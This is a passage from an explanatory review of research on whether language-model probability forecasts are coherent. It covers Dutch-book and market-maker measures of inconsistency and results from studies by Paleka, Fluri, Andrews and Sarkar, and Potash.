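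The distance makes it easy to allow for rounding. Rounding to four decimal places shifts each probability by at most 0.00005, so this alone can create a profit of at most 0.00005. With two decimal places, the limit would be 0.005, nearly half the profit in the stock example.

### A market maker that moves its prices

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) limits the bettor's winnings by letting the prices move. It treats a model's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell but adjusts the price as people trade. The paper uses a logarithmic market maker, so a bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The paper measures inconsistency by the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing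 new prices for all the claims.

For a claim x and its negation, with stated probabilities F(x) and F(not x), they derive a formula:

V = −2 log( √[F(x)(1 − F(not x))] + √[(1 − F(x))F(not x)] )

If the model assigns 0.5 to the claim and 0.6 to its negation, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The bettor makes this profit by lowering the claim's price from 0.5 to 0.449 and the negation's from 0.6 to 0.551. Whether the claim is true or false, one move loses money and the other makes slightly more than that loss.

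Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. They compare this threshold to giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the gap with sampling error. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often an event happened. For an event with probability p, the variance of the report is p(1 − p)/n. The measure divides the size of the violation by the matching spread. For a claim and its negation it is

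v = |F(x) + F(not x) − 1| / √[F(x)(1 − F(x)) + F(not x)(1 − F(not x)) + 0.001]

The 0.001 avoids division by zero when the model is certain. A check fails when v exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with 400 simulations. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to make the two measures about equally strict, so the number isn't an estimate of how noisy any real model is.

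They apply both measures to ten kinds of question set. In the table, A, B and C are yes-or-no claims about the future.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to one |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than either claim, and at least A plus B minus one |
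| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either claim, and no more than A plus B |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" |
| Double conditional | A times "B given A" times "C given both" equals all three together |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A given B" and "A given not B", weighted by the chances of B and not B |

If A doesn't happen, a question about B given A has no answer, and the bettor neither wins nor loses on it.

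### Noise, small probabilities and coverage

The three measures rank violations differently. The table applies them to a claim and its negation. For such a pair, the linear program's profit is half the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

| Claim, negation | Linear program | Market maker | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
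| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.50, 0.518 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.025 |
| 0.02, 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.120 |

The first two rows show how the measures treat noise. The gap in the second row is ten times as large as in the first. The linear program's profit is also ten times as large, but the market maker's profit is a hundred times as large. The logarithmic market maker measure therefore gives little weight to small gaps, which suits forecasters whose answers vary slightly each time, such as an election model that gives 48% in one run and 50% in the next.

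The linear program counts even small random errors as incoherence, so the tester has to average repeated answers. If a model's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.05 in one run and 0.95 in the next, each run allows a profit of 0.025, but the averages add up to 1 and allow none. The profit from the averaged answers can never exceed the mean of the profits from the separate runs. Any incoherence that remains after averaging many runs is systematic.

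The last two rows of the table are for small probabilities. A model that gives a patient a 2% chance of a heart attack and a 99.8% chance of no heart attack implies two risks, 2% and 0.2%. The linear program gives this pair the same score as 0.50 and 0.518, a difference few people would care about. The market maker gives it a score nearly 30 times worse, which seems right because one risk is ten times the other. But the pair still passes both of Paleka and colleagues' thresholds, which they set with elections in mind, and a hospital would need a much stricter threshold.

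The market-maker measure is also a distance to the coherent set, but it defines distance differently. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a family of such distance measures. They include squared differences and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which follows from the logarithmic rule and measures how much extra surprise a forecaster should expect from using the wrong probabilities. None of these measures is a neutral choice, and the best one depends on which errors would do the most harm.

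A bigger difference is that each of the ten checks looks at only a few related claims, while the linear program uses all the answers at once. Suppose three people have applied for one job and a model gives each of them a 0.5 chance of getting it. A tester who looked only at pairs would find nothing wrong, because any two of those numbers add up to one, which is allowed. But all three add up to 1.5, so a bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each applicant takes in 0.5 and pays out at most a third, for a sure profit of at least 0.167.

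Dragonevskiy describes a series of tests between local and exhaustive, in which bettors may trade on at most two claims at once, then three, and so on. Allowing more claims never lowers the profit, but it requires more computation. Checking every set of a fixed size stays manageable, but deciding whether an arbitrary collection of logically related claims is fully coherent is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The linear program avoids this difficulty only while the list of outcomes is short. The stock questions have four outcomes for one day and 256 for four days, but 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million.

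Local checks are therefore the practical choice for miscellaneous questions about the news. They also cover conditional probabilities, which *Dutch Books for Language Models* doesn't elicit.

Totals from either method need careful interpretation. Paleka and colleagues add up the profits from separate sets of questions, while the linear program in effect gives only the largest violation. If one stock's answers allow a profit of 0.01 and another's allow 0.02, the program gives 0.02 for the two together. It also divides each gap among the events involved, so a gap of 0.0334 between two numbers gives a profit of 0.0167, but the same gap across the three stock events gave 0.01113.

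### What a perfect score leaves open

*Dutch Books for Language Models* gives an extreme example of a coherent but useless forecaster, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No choice of questions would expose them. Real models can come close to this. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters had near-zero incoherence and near-maximal confidence on most questions, and calls part of the apparent coherence "confident degeneration".

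The opposite strategy is to answer 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes their negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the rules in their table, it also passes the consequence, "and-or", "and" and "or" checks, for a total of seven out of ten. It fails the "but" check, because 0.5 isn't 0.5 plus 0.5, and both conditional checks, because 0.5 times 0.5 isn't 0.5. On the stock questions, the linear program easily detects the inconsistency. Four ranges at 0.5 each add up to two, so selling a quarter of a ticket on each range guarantees a profit of 0.25.

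The score also depends on which questions the tester chose. If the stock questions had covered only the two narrow ranges, 0.4000 and 0.3833 would have looked coherent. Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so profits from different sets of questions aren't comparable, and a score of zero shows only that the answers to the questions in that set are coherent.

Mistakes in the questions can also create false violations. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the combined questions and the detailed rules for resolving them. Two questions that look like opposites may both resolve to "no" if their rules leave a gap. A model that accounted for the gap would be right but would fail the negation check. They used another model call to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical structure, though this filtering can also make mistakes. The stock ranges don't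 have this problem, because their relations hold by construction.

Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

### An agent that never bets

Frank Ramsey mentioned Dutch books in passing in the 1920s, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether the threat of a sure loss shows that incoherent beliefs are irrational. Susan Vineberg's entry on Dutch book arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections. The most obvious is that people can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Another comes from Hájek, who points out that reversing the trades in any Dutch book produces a "Czech book", in which the incoherent person is sure to win. The possibility of a sure loss therefore seems to prove no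 more than the possibility of a sure gain.

A set of bets can also be unattractive even if each one is fine alone. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, and then the bookmaker can't complete the book. Brian Hedden also objects that saying people should trade in either direction at a price equal to their credence already assumes that their credences in a claim and its negation add up to one, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

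One response is that the bets only illustrate a fault already in the beliefs. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares believing P more strongly than "P or Q" with the plain logical error of believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Vineberg is not convinced that the bets reveal a fault in beliefs alone, because a belief makes a bet fair only when combined with preferences about money. The fault might lie in that combination.

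These objections mostly don't rule out the approach, even though a language model owns no money and takes no bets. A positive score shows only that no single distribution fits the numbers, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or bets. Czech books exist in the same cases as Dutch books and are the same size, so they give the same score. The bus fare doesn't matter because the calculation only adds up payouts. A tester who dislikes talk of betting can instead report the distance and say that at least one of the three stock probabilities has to change by 0.01113 or more.

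Coherence also matters for accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. No forecast scores better than a coherent one in every possible outcome. The result holds for the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule that likewise rewards honest reports. Pruss (2021) later showed in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

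For example, the forecast of 0.20 for rain and 0.30 for a mild day with rain is incoherent, because every mild day with rain is a day with rain. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.25 to both. The table adds up the squared errors on the two claims.

| What happens | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and wet | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Cold and wet | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Dry | 0.130 | 0.125 |

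The coherent forecast scores better in all three cases, though by only 0.005 in two of them. Users who want accurate forecasts therefore have a reason to prefer it, whether or not the model has goals of its own.

The strongest remaining objection is that coherence requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out yet. A mathematician who gave Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of 0.9 in 1990, before anyone had proved it, was being reasonable, but a bettor who knew the proof could have won money from them with certainty. The same goes for a model that gives different probabilities to two complicated questions because it didn't notice they were equivalent. The objection matters little for the stock questions, since anyone can see that the range from −1 to 1 consists of the two smaller ranges.

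## Do forecasts given in separate conversations fit together?

Forecasts given in separate conversations usually don't fit together. In the three main studies, from 2023 to 2026, every language model that answered related questions in separate conversations gave some probabilities that no single distribution could produce. The smallest contradictions were a fraction of a percentage point, and the most inconsistent forecasts were nearly as incoherent as answering 50% to every question.

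Chatbots usually give forecasts in separate conversations. If one person asks for the chance of rain and another asks for the chance of a mild day with rain, the model computes each answer without access to the other, and neither person can notice a contradiction.

### Early results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted a way to find mistakes in model answers that people can't check, such as forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs.

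They ran four checks: negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule. The monotonicity check uses quantities that can only move in one direction. For example, forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 should never rise. The Bayes' rule check tests whether P(A given B) times P(B) equals P(B given A) times P(A), since both products are the probability of A and B together.

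Fluri and colleagues measure each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and call it strong if it is above 0.2. On the negation check, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

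GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule, where strong violations fell only from 35 of the 51 sets of questions to 30. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors after models learn to pass simple ones. That may be right, but the table exaggerates how much harder the Bayes' rule check is. Its violation size is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.4 to A given B and 0.5 to B given A. The products are 0.20 and 0.25, which is a strong violation, although raising the 0.4 to 0.5 would make them equal. An error of the same size on the negation check isn't a strong violation.

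Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They also told the models to write out the opposite of each question, then answer both in the same conversation. GPT-4's strong negation failures dropped from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Its Bayes' rule failures went from 30 sets back up to 35, which could be chance. Telling the models to put each question into a standard form before answering didn't clearly help with rewordings. The only instruction that worked was the one to answer a question and its opposite together, and it helped only with the negation check.

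The paper also tests a chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in a fifth of 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% of them by more than 0.5. Increasing the engine's search eightfold, which makes it stronger, reduced the number of these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

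### Ten checks and a link to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. They built the checks from questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and others they generated from news articles. Most models answered 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each check. The outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores.

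The table gives o1-mini's failure rates under the market-maker measure. The threshold for failure is about as inconsistent as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The last two columns give the correlation, across all the forecasters, between inconsistency on a check and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, sites | Correlation, news |
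|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

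The failures were large. The average profit on o1-mini's negation pairs was 0.07 to 0.08, about what a bettor would make from a model that gave a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.75. The model failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, so the word "not" probably wasn't the main difficulty. Its probability for an event changed a lot between versions of the question, however the versions differed. It did best on the consequence and "and" checks, but these are easier to pass because they only require a number to stay on the right side of a limit, which many careless answers will do.

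The conditional check had the strongest correlation with Brier scores, 0.92 on questions from the forecasting sites. Error rates on a standard test of exam questions had a correlation of only 0.55 with Brier scores on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. If consistency predicts accuracy, it could help evaluate forecasts about the distant future before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 sets of questions that resolve in 2028 for this purpose.

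The 0.92 correlation should be discounted somewhat because it is the highest of 40 in the paper, which reports ten checks on two sets of questions with two measures. The same check reached only 0.71 on the news questions. The 0.92 is also based on just 14 forecasters, many of which were the same model with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Even with a dozen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.71 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

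Still, both conditional checks correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, and most of the other checks didn't. One possible reason is that a forecaster that stays close to 50% on everything fails the conditional checks but passes the negation check. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

### Fifteen models on the stock questions

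The most thorough test is *Dutch Books for Language Models*, by Andrews and Sarkar. They picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, a model answered the 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. They then used the linear program to find the largest sure profit.

Among the fifteen models tested, GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest mean profit, at 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, had the highest, at 0.1994. Since the profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent. Its mean profit was not far below the 0.25 that a model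 would score by answering 50% to all 14 questions.

The 2026 frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, fall in between. All of them were less coherent on this task than an open model from the previous year. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the results don't compare the models at their best, but they do reflect the settings many users get.

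Accuracy varied far less than profit. Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Among the 105 possible pairs of models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 101 pairs on profit but only 32 on Brier score.

The task explains the narrow range of Brier scores more than the models do. Nobody can predict tomorrow's return very well from the previous 60 returns. If returns followed a bell curve exactly, the four ranges would have probabilities of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, and a forecaster who gave those numbers would average about 0.205 over the 14 questions. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Real returns don't follow the curve exactly, so a model can score better than 0.205, but only slightly.

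The rankings on coherence and accuracy mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is weaker support for the link that Paleka and colleagues found than it might appear, because the stock questions require almost no knowledge beyond how often returns land in each range. A model that gives contradictory versions of those frequencies must get some of them wrong, so its incoherence is a large part of its inaccuracy. On questions about elections or wars, accuracy depends much more on knowledge, and a model can be coherent without knowing anything about the subject.

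Some of the newer models may have seen stock prices from late 2025 in training. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this could affect the accuracy scores, although not the validity of the coherence measure. But memorised outcomes would improve a model's scores on both accuracy and coherence, because a forecaster who is certain of the true outcome is also perfectly coherent. The models can't have memorised much, though, because their Brier scores are so close to the bell-curve figure.

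### Is a profit of 0.002 too small to matter?

GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027) is small, but rounding doesn't explain it. The average is about 40 times the 0.00005 that rounding to four decimal places can produce.

The profit also varied widely around its average. It was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. The 15 stock-days with a profit of at least 0.005 account for more than half of the total. Someone who used the model every day would find its answers nearly coherent most of the time, but would occasionally find two numbers that were several points off. Even a gap of more than three points between the probability of one range and the sum of the probabilities of its two parts produced a profit of only 0.011.

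Even so, the objection is partly right. If a port authority multiplies two probabilities and one of them is off by 0.2 percentage points, that error will be negligible next to the other errors. An error of that size would matter for the risk of a missed heart attack, which may itself be only 0.2%, but the stock questions don't involve probabilities that small.

GPT-OSS-120B is the most favourable case for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for most of their experiments partly because early trials on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent. The task is also about as easy as a coherence test can be, since the questions are worded unambiguously and require no logic beyond adding up ranges. The interesting question is whether a nearly coherent model stays that way when the task gets slightly harder.

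Moving the target date further into the future is one way to make the task harder. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years later, assuming that the company was still listed. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, each more than three times the next-day figure.

### Questions that link two forecasts

Incoherence also grew when questions connected one forecast to another. For each of the 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of both stocks, then asked the 14 questions about each stock and 16 about the two together, such as the probability that stock A falls below −1 while stock B lands between 0 and 1. Adding the joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024 over the separate questions alone, an increase larger than the original profit of 0.0021. Just mentioning a second stock in the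 prompt also raised the profit, even when the researchers counted only the answers about one stock.

Questions that linked different days had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns up to four days ahead, first for each day separately and then in combinations, such as a rise on both of the first two days.

Some of this is unavoidable, because adding questions can only raise the profit. To separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of the links between them, the researchers compared groups of eight questions. Each group had four questions about stock A alone, one per range, and four joint questions about stocks A and B. In the linked groups, the joint questions paired a single range of stock A with each of the four ranges of stock B. If the model gives 0.16 to A falling below −1, its probabilities for A falling below −1 with B in each range have to add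 up to 0.16. In the dispersed groups, each joint question used a different range of stock A, so no such sum applied.

The linked groups had a mean profit 0.00097 higher than the dispersed groups when the links were between stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison between days. Both differences are well outside the margin of error. A linked group contains one more equation that the answers can violate, so it can reveal contradictions that a dispersed group would miss. The differences therefore don't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. They do show that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for two stocks or two days together often disagree with its forecasts for each one alone, and that asking only simple questions makes the model look more coherent than it is.

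This matters for anyone who uses models to analyse scenarios, since a scenario is a combination of events. An analyst might ask for the probability of a recession, then for the probability of a recession with high inflation. The stock forecasts were least consistent on questions of this kind.

### What changes when the prompt changes

All the remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B and the 14 next-day questions, with one change to the prompt at a time.

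The biggest improvement came from asking all 14 questions in one conversation, which reduced incoherence almost to zero. The remainder was about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but putting two less closely related events in the same prompt increased incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar drop within a single conversation on questions about world events.

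The model can add up probabilities and produce a coherent set of forecasts when it can see that it needs one. This doesn't show that it had coherent forecasts all along and merely reported them badly in separate conversations. The probabilities of the four ranges must add up to one, and every other event is a combination of ranges, so three numbers determine all 14 answers. A model that made up three numbers and did the arithmetic correctly would get a perfect score. Someone who asks a single question also doesn't benefit from this ability unless the model works through the related questions unprompted.

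When Andrews and Sarkar averaged five answers to each question, the profit fell only modestly. The model had given the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so its incoherence is mostly systematic.

That conclusion may not extend to the other 14 models, which answered each question only once. Models' forecasts can vary more between runs than GPT-OSS-120B's do. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, found that forecasts typically changed by about two percentage points between runs, but one DeepSeek model's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on a fifth of the trials.

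If the probabilities given for an event and its complement each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, their sum will differ from one by 0.023 on average, even if both are right in the long run. That alone allows an average profit of 0.011, five times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B, and the linear program may find a larger one using the other 12 answers. Noise of this size can't explain a profit of 0.199, but it could explain a good part of the profit for any model whose answers are nearly coherent. Averaging several runs would show how much.

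Giving the model a count of how many past returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling it to do the counting itself and then apply its own judgement made them much less coherent, perhaps because its judgement varied between questions. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a recent headline about it reduced coherence a lot. A forecaster may well need the headline to make accurate forecasts, so the prompt that gives the most coherent forecasts isn't necessarily the best one to use.

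Even remarks unrelated to the stock made forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person making the request, and six of them raised incoherence significantly. These included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", a mention of having had coffee that morning, and statements that the person was frightened or had invested savings in the company. Of the two most harmful notes, one expressed optimism and the other offered an admittedly uninformed guess of around 70%. The largest increases in incoherence were about tenfold.

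Small changes in each answer can produce an effect that large. Suppose a mention of 70% pulls every probability one-twentieth of the way towards 0.7. A probability of 0.16 rises to 0.187, and one of 0.34 rises to 0.358. These changes are hard to notice, but the probabilities of the four ranges now add up to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range makes a sure profit of 0.0225, more than ten times the original average.

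The model's answers are partly defensible in the case of the uninformed guess. In one conversation someone guesses 70% for an event, and in another someone guesses 70% for its complement. A forecaster who gave each guess a little weight would be responding to different information each time, so the two answers wouldn't have to add up to one. This defence doesn't work for the phone battery. It doesn't work for optimism either, because every question comes with the same feeling about the same stock. Optimism could reasonably make a price rise seem more likely, but a fall should then seem less likely by the same amount.

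### One task and mostly one model

The study contains 365,100 answers, but 345,500 of them came from GPT-OSS-120B. The other 14 models contributed 1,400 each, all to the basic version of the task. These data therefore don't show whether the phone battery would affect Claude Opus 5, or whether Mistral Small 3.2 would become coherent if it saw all 14 questions at once. GPT-OSS-120B may also be a poor guide to how the other models respond, because it is unusually coherent and almost never changes its answer.

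The stock task is limited because its ranges come from a single number line, the prompt supplies all the data, and the model doesn't have to interpret news or decide what a question means. Andrews and Sarkar say their results are not direct evidence about other subjects. Paleka and colleagues covered a much wider range of events, but they tested models from 2024 and used model-written questions, whose logical relations are less certain.

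The ranking of the 15 models is also less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest, because those intervals only account for the choice of dates and stocks. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the order would stay the same with a different prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, one irrelevant sentence in the prompt changed the profit by a factor of ten. The profits of all 15 models span a factor of about 100, so if they were evenly spaced by ratio, each model's profit would be only about 1.4 times that of the next more coherent model.

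## Do models combine and update probabilities correctly?

Current models solve simple probability problems almost perfectly when the prompt supplies every number and they can reason before answering. When they have to estimate some of the numbers themselves, their answers are less consistent with each other. Without reasoning first, they get even the arithmetic wrong. The stock questions couldn't show much of this, because the probabilities of their ranges only have to add up. A port authority also has to multiply probabilities, and a doctor has to revise one after seeing a blood test result.

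### A hidden cause

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a storm will hit a port, 0.9 that the port will close if it does, and 0.2 that the port will close if it doesn't. By the rule of total probability, the chance of a closure should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the model answers 0.70 to the direct question, its probabilities are incoherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measures the gap in log-odds and calls it the residual:

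r = ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.85 − 0.49 = 0.36

A positive residual means that the direct answer is higher than the one built from the parts. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. LawZero plans to build a Predictor whose training would make the two routes agree. That plan prompted the test, but Potash ran it on ordinary models without such training.

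Potash's prompts don't state the cause, so the model has to infer it from records. In one item, three sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. According to the prompt, claims of this kind are true 30% of the time and 65% of sources are careful. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also lists how the sources' past reports turned out. One source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that the plant will stay open. Given all the records, the probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258, and the probability that it is careless is 0.742. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model estimates these five probabilities in five separate conversations.

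Other items involve an inspection log for a machine with one of three faults, a table of battery tests, or a chain of invented facts adapted from the fact-checking dataset HoVer. A chain might consist of the claims that a publisher has its offices in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about certain subjects. The whole chain is true only if every claim in it is. Each type of item except the battery tests has one version with every probability stated and another with phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful".

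### Noise and persistent incoherence

Random variation between answers can produce a residual, just as it can produce an arbitrage profit. To measure this variation, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three residuals for a question are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42, the model's answers are inconsistent in the same way each time. If they are −0.40, 0.10 and 0.30, they average to zero and look like noise.

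Three answers can't settle the matter for any single question, so Potash combines all of them:

persistent residual = √(mean of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is a question's average residual over the three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over the questions. Averaging three noisy values leaves a third of the variance, so without the subtraction a coherent but noisy model would look incoherent. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistent residual counts as zero.

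The mean residual in the table comes from the first wording only, so it includes both noise and persistent incoherence. All columns except the second and last are in log-odds. The second gives the same average gap in percentage points.

| Model | Mean residual | Points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
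| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Opus's persistent residual is zero, but the interval reaches 0.14, so Opus may not be perfectly coherent.

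Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual for different reasons. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's residual, while Gemini's estimates are inconsistent in much the same way under every wording. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items (median residual 0.013) but far off on a few. Its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual because squaring gives those few items more weight.

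A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent part of the error, because the direction of the error mostly varies from question to question. On some of the chains of facts, Haiku and DeepSeek gave the whole claim a higher probability than their own answers about its parts justified, a mistake similar to the conjunction fallacy in people. Gemini gave the whole claim a lower probability than its answers about the parts justified.

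The means come from only 90 items per model, and the persistent residuals come from only 83 questions. DeepSeek and GLM ran at high reasoning effort, Grok at low and the others at medium, so the ranking partly reflects Potash's choices and budget.

### Where the gaps appear

On the fault and source items that state every probability, no model had a mean residual above 0.055. Each mean covers only five items, but the pattern is clear enough to show that all seven models can do the calculation. Verbal descriptions alone cause little error. On the fault items described in words, six of the seven models had mean residuals between 0.04 and 0.11. The largest residuals came from chains of facts described in words, where the means ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku. Stating the probabilities in those chains reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's mean to 0.01, but Haiku's was still 0.38 and DeepSeek's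 0.19, so the weaker models' errors come partly from long calculations.

In the battery tests, a table shows how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging, for an older and a newer production line. Technicians mostly charged the older line's batteries slowly, so the two charging groups contain different mixtures of batteries. The model has to estimate the share that would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly. In one table, the older line makes up 54% of the batteries, and 79.1% of its slowly charged batteries kept their capacity, against 38.6% for the newer line. Weighting each line's rate by its share of the batteries gives the correct answer, 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the overall success rate among slowly charged batteries (132 of 196), although it gave all four numbers in the sum correctly in its other conversations.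 GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. The models otherwise got these items almost exactly right.

Potash could compute the correct probability for every item, and so could also relate incoherence to error. Within each model, larger residuals went with less accurate direct answers (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because if the direct answer and the sum differ by 0.5, at least one of them is 0.25 or more from the correct probability. Another part probably comes from mixing easy and hard items. Over all models, the direct answer's average error was 0.09 when the prompt stated the probabilities and 0.69 when it used words, and most models' residuals were larger on the worded items too. A large residual is still a useful warning for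 someone who doesn't know the correct probability.

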